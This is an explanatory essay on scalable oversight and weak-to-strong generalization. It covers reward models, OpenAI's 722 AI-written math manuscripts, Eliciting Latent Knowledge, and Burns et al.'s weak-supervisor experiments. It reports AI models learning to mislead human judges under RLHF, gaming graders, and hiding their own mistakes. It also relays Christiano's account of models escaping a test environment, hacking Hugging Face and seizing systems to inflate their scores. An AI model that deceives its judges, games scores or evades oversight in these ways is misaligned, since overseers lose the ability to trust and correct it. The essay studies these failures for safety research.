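# Supervising AI when people cannot check the answers: weak supervision and self-generated feedback

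## When people cannot check an answer

Developers turn a language model into a useful assistant largely by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works as intended only if the person or program giving the scores can tell good answers from bad ones. That is easy for a sum or a menu translation. But whoever scores a 200-page proof, or a diagnosis that requires three kinds of specialist working together, may not know whether the answer is right, and training will still push the model towards high-scoring answers. Researchers call the problem of giving reliable feedback on such tasks scalable oversight, and use the same name for the methods they propose for it.

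### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Formally, they minimize the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text). Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. The model learns a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning this way, but it is trained only to continue text, so it also learns to repeat the mistakes that most people make when writing about a subject.

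Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers pair each prompt with an answer that a human labeller wrote or approved, and run the same procedure on the pairs. The model learns to imitate the labellers, which is fine for tasks the labellers can do.

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a written answer. The model produces answers of its own, something scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well. When the scores come from human preferences, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number r, and they choose its parameters so that the numbers predict the picks:

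P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

People are expected to pick each answer half the time when the scores are equal, and to pick A about 88% of the time when A scores two points higher. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person will read. The language model is trained to maximize the average of r(answer) − β × D, where D measures how far its probabilities have moved from their starting values and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

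For some tasks, developers don't need a human judge. If an exercise has a known answer, a program has a test suite, or a theorem has a formal statement that software can check a proof against, an objective check can assign a reward of 1 or 0, called a verifiable reward.

When a model is asked for the safe dose of a drug, the ground truth is the correct dose, whether or not anyone has access to it. The intended target is the property developers want the answer to have, which here is truth. Training raises a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the target, such as the reward model's score. The proxy stays close to the target if the labellers know pharmacology. Otherwise they may judge answers by fluency and a confident tone, and the reward model will then score answers higher for those qualities. A model can learn a labeller's regular mistakes along with the labeller's knowledge.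 A verifiable reward is also a proxy, though usually a closer one. For example, developers want a program that works, but the test suite shows only that it passes those tests.

### Four obstacles to checking

People may be unable to check an answer because checking costs too much, no judge has the necessary expertise, the outcome lies years ahead, or they share no criterion of correctness. Distinguishing these problems matters because they need different remedies. A bigger budget, for example, can cover the cost of checking but can't give people a shared criterion.

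Checking a long proof can take expertise as well as time, even though every step is on the page. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Few people may be able to review a proof in a narrow field, and there may be nobody who can review one that joins two narrow fields. Someone could still spend a year learning the missing field, so whether the obstacle is time or expertise depends on how much time anyone is willing to fund.

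A diagnosis that spans specialties can require expertise that no single doctor has. If a patient has failing kidneys, a rash and numb feet, a nephrologist, a dermatologist and a neurologist can each check part of the diagnosis, but none of them can check the claim that a single disease explains all three problems. A panel helps, but someone still has to combine its members' judgments, and the diagnosis may depend on an interaction that none of them has seen. A biopsy later settles the question for some patients, but developers cannot get that kind of confirmation for every training example.

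Neither money nor expertise makes it possible to check a ten-year forecast when it is made. An expert economist can check the arithmetic and the sources, but not whether the prediction is right. By the time the outcome is known, the model will be long out of use. Even then, one outcome proves little. If an event given a 70% chance does not happen, the forecast may still have been good. It takes many forecasts to see whether events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Developers can train on questions that resolve within weeks as a proxy and hope the skill carries over to ten-year forecasts.

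Ethical judgements, such as whether a hospital may end life support against a family's wishes, pose a different problem. Two careful people can agree on every medical and legal fact and still disagree, with no expert whose verdict both would accept. Even if there is a correct answer, as moral realists hold, a developer who collects labels on such questions is recording whose criterion prevailed, and more skilled labellers would not change that. A method designed to recover a hidden correct answer has no clear target if people cannot agree on what would make an answer correct.

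### Why checking is often easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 would take most people minutes of trial and error, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Many useful tasks are also easier to check than to do, which is why a judge can often supervise work they could not have done themselves.

Proof checkers are the clearest example of a reward that can be verified even when nobody knows the answer. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a mathematical argument so exactly that a computer can check each step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that a model may generate thousands of flawed arguments without doing harm, because the software rejects them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems, all open as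 of August 2026, each with a formal statement in Lean that a model scores by proving or disproving.

Human judges also have some of this advantage. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, roughly estimates its size from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences. The company's generalist contractors could evaluate answers well above the level at which they could write them, and the difference was equivalent to about 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute. This margin is large but finite, and it was measured on ordinary requests from InstructGPT's users.

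Checking an answer is sometimes not much easier than producing it. Confirming an answer takes more work than refuting it, because a referee must check every line of a proof to vouch for it but needs to find only one wrong sign to reject it. A test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of, so code that passes can still fail on others. And on some tasks checking was never much easier, since judging whether 70% is the right probability for an event ten years away takes about the same knowledge as producing the estimate.

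### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A large test of this began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model into a public repository. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with protocols for revising and citing the papers. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts claims of a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems, special cases for another 27%, and a complete Lean certificate for 42%. For the other 58%, readers have only the model's prose and whatever screening OpenAI did before publication.

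Errors turned up within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one of them broke its central argument and a construction that two further papers relied on. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, and they are probably right. The quick withdrawals are mildly encouraging about human checking, but they are evidence only about papers that somebody read closely.

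The best-confirmed and most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open for over 160 years. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's 199-page paper proves a weaker claim, that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean version of the proof passes the checker and that an outsider has replicated the check. They add that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for rigging. By 19 October number theorists had also worked through the argument themselves, which is why Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singles it out from other recent AI proofs.

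Most of the batch has had far less attention than this. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty; seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalized share at about 42%. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on as well. Two of the four obstacles, cost and expertise, apply here because hundreds of papers appeared at once and only a small number of readers can check each one.

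A Lean certificate shows only that the code proves the statement written at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet done that for the batch. Three other recent results, none of them among the 722, show how much work that step can take.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem by a different argument. The result is therefore probably correct, but the Lean proof does not guarantee the argument in the paper.

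OpenAI's next big claim, on 26 October, concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics. Five outside physicists had to compare around a million lines of Lean with the problem the code was supposed to express. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

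Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers within a day. Those programs do not test whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, and Hindustan Times could find nobody outside the team who had reported checking that. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the proof can only be wrong if all of the checkers share unnoticed bugs. The remaining doubt is presumably small, since the statement of the hypothesis is short and James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%. It would be larger for a theory like Yang–Mills, where writing down the problem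 is itself substantial mathematics.

People may also want proofs they can learn from, not only correct ones. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A Lean certificate does not measure whether people can learn from a proof, so a model could get a perfect score from the checker while its papers grew steadily less readable.

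### Two ways to respond

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the term scalable oversight with an example in which the obstacle was the evaluator's time. A user could judge how well a cleaning robot had done by inspecting an office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The emphasis has since moved to the evaluator's expertise. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) traces the term to the 2016 paper and describes the question as how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed those of the evaluator.

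One response is to improve the judge. Developers can give the human rater an AI assistant that points out flaws, have two models argue opposite sides, or split a task into pieces small enough for a person to assess. The other response is to leave the judge unchanged and try to make the learner generalize well from the judge's imperfect labels. Researchers hope that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which knowledge to use. When a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Some writers use "scalable oversight" only for improving the judge, while Overman and Bayati use it for both responses.

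Ansh, an AI safety researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, sees the two approaches as separate ways to address the same problem and wants researchers to combine them. In one suggested combination, a rater compares two answers, may ask the model to criticize both, and states how confident they are in their final choice. The reward model then trains only on the confident choices. The critiques improve the rater's judgment, and dropping the doubtful labels makes it easier for the reward model to generalize correctly.

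Ansh also questions whether uncheckable tasks are simply the hardest ones. Designing secure cryptography may be just as difficult as research on AI safety, and people may be better at judging it only because more work has gone into the field. If so, developers could train a model on hard tasks in a field they understand and rely on the skill transferring to a neighbouring field, instead of training on easy tasks and relying on it transferring to harder ones. This is an intuition rather than a finding, and Ansh grants that it is weaker for fields as far apart as cryptography and population ethics.

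Neither response covers all four obstacles. A better judge helps with cost and expertise, but does little for a forecast whose outcome is ten years away. Generalization could in principle extend to that forecast, but people would have to trust the answer without checking it. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" and objects to it, partly because a highly capable model could work out which questions nobody can check and behave differently on those. The essay therefore also proposes using a model that relies on generalization to cross-check one trained by other means. When a question has no criterion of correctness, neither response works until somebody decides what to aim for.

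Self-generated feedback, meaning training signals computed from a model's own outputs, probabilities or judgements, can serve either purpose. A model that criticizes its own answer for a human rater improves the rater's judgement. A model that trains on whichever answer it gives most often has no outside judge, so the result depends on whether its most frequent answers tend to be correct. The same essay lists many consistency checks, such as asking a question in different words, comparing an answer with the model's own explanation of it, and testing whether its stated probabilities obey the axioms. A model that passed all of them would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". The author bets that each added check makes consistent lying harder, until the model can no longer manage it. This bet concerns deliberate deception, however, and a model that is sincerely and consistently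 wrong would easily pass the same checks.

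## Random errors and systematic errors in feedback

Whether a supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern strongly affects how far training can overcome them. A random error is unrelated to the content of the question. For example, a tired labeller might click the wrong box on a question that a colleague would probably get right. A systematic error follows a pattern, so a model can learn to predict and copy it. If every doctor in a hospital learned the same outdated rule about a drug, they will all give the same wrong answer whenever the rule applies.

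### What more labels can fix

Suppose five people answer a yes/no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

With 25 people the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure keeps climbing towards 100% as more people join.

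Now suppose that all the labellers share a misconception that makes them answer 30% of the questions wrong, and that they answer the rest correctly. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time, but so is the majority, however many labellers there are. Real labels contain both kinds of error. If a shared misconception covers 20% of the questions and each labeller independently gets one in eight of the others wrong, each label is again 70% accurate. Taking the majority of five labels per question raises accuracy to about 79%, and adding more labels can't raise it above 80%.

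A developer can therefore tell little from a labeller's accuracy about how much collecting more labels would help. Agreement between labellers can even be misleading. Two independent labellers who are each 70% accurate agree only 58% of the time, while two who share the misconception always agree. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would choose the second pair, even though collecting more of their labels wouldn't correct their errors.

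Training can average out random errors even with only one label per question, because a model learns from many similar questions. The standard training loss is −log p(label), and if 30% of labels are wrong at random, this loss is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 70%. If the model then outputs the more likely answer, it is right every time. A student can become more accurate than its teacher this way, and the theorems on weak-to-strong generalization give further conditions for this.

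Systematic errors reverse the incentive, so training favours a model that copies the labellers' misconception. Such a model can predict every label with certainty, which brings its loss to zero, while a model that gives the true answer a probability of 70% has an average loss of about 0.61 per question (using natural logarithms).

Whether an error counts as random also depends on the learner. Suppose labellers often misread double negatives. A small model that can't parse double negatives can't predict these errors, so they act as random noise in its training data, but a larger model can learn when the labellers go wrong. The same data set can therefore become more misleading as models improve.

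### The argument from latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop this worry into a general argument. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of locks and sensors. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. In some plans, the footage would look good because someone had tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. Developers therefore add a component called the reporter, which uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

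Training could produce an honest reporter, which the report calls the direct translator. It finds what the model represents about the diamond and puts that into words. Training could also produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that instead. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model represents the truth about the diamond.
2. The labels record what people believe about the diamond.
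3. Where people are right, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so they fit the labels equally well.
4. Where people are wrong, the human simulator fits the labels better.
5. Fitting the labels therefore does not select the direct translator.

If people mislabel 200 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, the honest reporter matches 98% of the labels and the simulator matches all of them. Removing the 200 bad labels only makes the two tie. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that even with a perfect list of answers, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is the truth, and might as well choose at random.

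The claim that the model represents the truth is the most open to doubt. Christiano and colleagues infer it from successful prediction. If a model correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, the model must somehow represent the tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) starts from the same assumption. It studies a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an output, and looks for patterns that track the truth even when the output is false. Everyday use also provides evidence that models can fail to report what they can recognize. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems that the model failed to flag but identified immediately when asked about them. But the assumption fails where the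 model can't work out the answer any better than people can. For example, if a model can't make a reliable ten-year forecast, no method of questioning will extract one.

Human labels record what the labelers believe, but developers can choose labelers who know more. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the building, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage. A reporter that simulates the observers would be wrong whenever they were fooled. The paper's counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more careful person, who checks for every trick a human operator could devise. It would fit the new labels but still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a model to predict well may take far fewer resources than training one to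 explain its predictions. If so, people's understanding would keep lagging behind the model's.

The human simulator's advantage on mislabelled cases depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If a labeller slips at random on 2% of questions, neither reporter can anticipate the slips, so the simulator gains nothing by modelling the labeller. It gains an advantage only from systematic errors, which it can learn to predict. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they are already worried that the two reporters score equally well when the labels are correct.

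### Might honest reporting be easier to learn?

If the two reporters tie, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily, and there are good reasons to think this could be the honest one. The direct translator only has to link human concepts to the model's own, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think, including how they draw conclusions from what they see. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalizing complex reporters during training.

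Christiano and colleagues reply that a model of human thinking has a fixed size, while translation can become more complicated as the AI's picture of the world grows. If the AI represents the room as a vast number of particles, the translator needs an elaborate rule to identify which ones make up the diamond, and at some point simulating a person would be simpler than translating.

They consider penalizing computation time more promising. The model has already worked out where the diamond is, so an honest reporter can look up the answer, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning on every question. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation, but the researchers say they can't rule out a data set that would give honesty a lasting advantage.

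They also consider comparing a reporter's answers across cases. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, it is probably simulating people. A bad reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent, though they call their argument on this point far from watertight. *ELK prize results*, from a contest run by their organization, the Alignment Research Center, describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that all fit the footage.

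Pretraining has made an honest reporter easier to learn. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says that models trained on human text understand human values "fairly innately now". If a model already uses something close to human concepts, translating them should be easy. But learning to predict what people write also gives the model much of what it needs to simulate people, so a reporter that does this has become easier to learn too. It is hard to say which of the two pretraining has helped more.

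All these counterexamples describe models that could exist. The report deliberately looks for the worst case and doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. It even calls the simplest approach, training on easy questions and hoping that honesty carries over, plausible at first sight. The argument shows that a good fit to human labels can't establish that a model is honest, but it doesn't show that trained models will be dishonest.

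### What optimization adds

So far the reporter has only matched labels people had already given. Reinforcement learning also searches for new answers the judge will accept, and can expose mistakes in the judge's method that never appeared in any data set.

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 1% of its attempts. The judge accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and each accepted answer gets a reward of 1. Suppose also that training maximizes average reward minus the usual penalty, β × D, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model then gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is that answer's average reward, with the results rescaled to sum to 1.

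If the judge accepts each wrong answer with probability 5%, a wrong answer has an average reward of 0.05, compared with 1 for a right answer. With β = 0.1, training raises the share of right answers from 1% to 99%. If the judge instead always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, such as those that quote an official-looking statistic, its error rate on the starting model's answers is the same, but the accepted wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones. Approval then rises from 6% to almost 100%, but accuracy stops at 17%, because the starting model gave about five of these persuasive wrong answers for every right one.

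This calculation assumes that training finds the best possible model. *article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al*, on LessWrong, objects that a flawed reward does not automatically select for behaviour that exploits it. Rewards strengthen the computations that produced the rewarded output, so a model that never quotes a fake statistic will never be reinforced for doing so. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary training finds a judge's blind spots.

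### Training models to win human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using models that are now far behind the frontier. They chose two tasks for which they knew the correct answers and could withhold them from the human judges. In the reading task, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

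The researchers did not ask for misleading answers. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check code with a couple of simple tests. This reward predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's.

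New judges then assessed answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. In all three set-ups, the judges' approval rose substantially while true accuracy barely improved.

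| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

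The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares answers to the same questions. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the answers from after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later answers and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

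Training changed the models' wrong answers in ways that made the judges' usual checks less likely to catch them. On the reading task, the original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so judges relied on running tests. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the judge wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the judge's checks, although it passed just 27% of the official tests and the original model's program passed 58%.

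The reading result is easier to discount than the programming result. The reading judges had only three minutes to check an argument against a long passage, and even before training they were wrong more than 40% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. The programming judges started from a better position and had better tools, but they still ended up accepting almost half of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and did not vary the judges' ability. More time or expertise might well have reduced the effect.

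Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance. One possible explanation is that the model did not represent its programs as wrong. In that case it had no latent knowledge to elicit, and the training had made it persuasive without making it dishonest in any ordinary sense.

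### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that the problem is not limited to small models, though they measure it differently. Batu El and colleagues at Stanford had pairs of models compete for an audience's approval and trained them on the winning texts. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* reports that sales performance rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Engagement with social media posts rose by 7.5%, while disinformation in them rose by 188.6%. The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, so the study shows what happens when developers optimize against a fallible judge, but it doesn't show how easily people are fooled.

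In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how far such habits spread in a Claude model that they had deliberately trained on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated on many other graded tasks. But when nothing suggested grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. If the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, it would do things it normally refused to do. In 2025, by contrast, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code led it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Qi's result is reassuring about ordinary conversations but less so about oversight, because the bad behaviour appeared when the model had signs that its output would be scored.

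Ordinary training may also discourage models from admitting mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told Transformer that reinforcement learning "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work" because graders would penalize those issues. Judges would then get less help from a model's own reports of its mistakes, which are among the easiest kinds of help to get. None of these newer accounts repeats Wen and colleagues' central measurement, the share of a model's wrong answers that human judges accept before and after training.

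### Christiano's lectures and the case for optimism

Paul Christiano, who wrote the latent knowledge report with Cotra and Xu, also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In October 2026 he said the method is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He made the broader case in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto the following month. The first, on 9 November, was titled "AI alignment: What's working and what's not" (AI Safety Foundation, *Watch live*, 2026).

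The published introduction to the lectures summarizes Christiano as claiming that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A grader can penalize only the cheating it detects, so a model that never cheats and a model that cheats only undetectably both avoid the penalty, much like the tie between the two reporters. On tasks that the model can't solve honestly, undetected cheating earns a higher score than honest work.

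Christiano's main example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to his account in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), models in an isolated test environment found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and that evaluators would penalize cheating if they noticed it. The models broke out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts code and AI models, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they had taken control of parts of OpenAI's systems and were giving themselves high scores. Christiano worries about the same kind of failure in the more capable systems of 2028. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

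The incident goes well beyond a model giving persuasive wrong answers, and it supports Christiano's claim that pursuing scores can lead to serious harm. It doesn't show how common this behaviour is, or that better-designed tests and penalties would fail to prevent it. Christiano describes the available fixes as promising but partial.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic. In March 2026, before the July incident and the lectures, he told Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Garriga-Alonso argued similarly that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Others share some of this confidence. In an August 2026 debate recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the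 research organization Resolution, indicated strong disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI, who said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond the reach of current human institutions.

Learning from mistakes works well when failures are as visible as a break-in at another company. It works less well for the failure that Wen and colleagues measured, because a developer who spot-checks a persuasive wrong answer may accept it too. Leike partly conceded this in January 2026, when he said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman.

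## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Researchers don't yet have superhuman models to study, but they can recreate part of the problem by making the supervisor weaker. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and trained a much larger model on its labels, including the incorrect ones. They reported that the large model usually became more accurate than the small one, though the size of the improvement varied greatly from task to task.

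### OpenAI's experiment

The team used pretrained models that shared GPT-4's general design and training data but differed in size. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For each pairing of a small model with a larger one, the researchers did the following:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on ground-truth labels for half of a dataset. This made it the weak supervisor.
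2. The supervisor labelled the other half. On yes/no questions each label was a probability, such as a 70% chance of "yes".
3. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels, to estimate the best performance the student could have reached.
5. They tested all three models on new questions with known answers.

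The performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three test results into one number:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on ground truth 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 available points, so the PGR is 0.5. It would be 0 if the student did no better than its supervisor, 1 if it matched the copy, and negative if it did worse than the supervisor. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. Here, a PGR of 0.8 would mean 84% accuracy, or about one wrong answer in six.

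Training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, and a student that matched all of them would make all the same mistakes, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that the labels would instead elicit what the student had already learned in pretraining. One of their side experiments supports this: with five solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as models fine-tuned on ground truth.

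### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions. Even with very weak supervisors, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is more encouraging, because AI models will keep growing while their human supervisors stay the same.

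In chess, by contrast, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap for any given supervisor. The models had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. The PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students with very weak supervisors played worse than they had before any fine-tuning. The pretraining data included games by strong players, so these models already had some skill at chess, and the weak labels made them use less of it.

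Reward modelling gave the worst results. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. This is a serious weakness, because developers use reward models to train their assistants. The experiment also didn't include training a chatbot against the reward model, so the results don't show what would happen once reinforcement learning began to exploit the reward model's errors.

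The researchers found a partial remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all three. In chess, bootstrapping helped. They used the supervisor's labels to train a slightly larger model, which then labelled fresh puzzles for the next size up, and so on through two intermediate models. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

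For reward models, the team first trained the student to continue the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This made the subject matter more familiar and raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The PGR reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the point of highest true accuracy. But finding that point requires ground truth, so developers can't use this second step when nobody knows the answers.

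### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on language tasks came from giving the student some credit for its own opinion. Burns and colleagues replaced the ordinary training loss with

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the supervisor's probability, and h is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. The number α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Over the first fifth of training, it rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

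This loss trains the student towards a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student stays with "yes" and becomes slightly more confident. Ordinary training would have pulled its probability down towards 30%.

Rather than fixing the rounding threshold at 50%, the researchers reset it for every batch of questions so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes", matching the datasets, which they had balanced between "yes" and "no". This stops the student from drifting into giving the same answer to everything. It also means the method uses knowledge of what share of the correct answers are "yes", although a developer could estimate that from the supervisor's labels.

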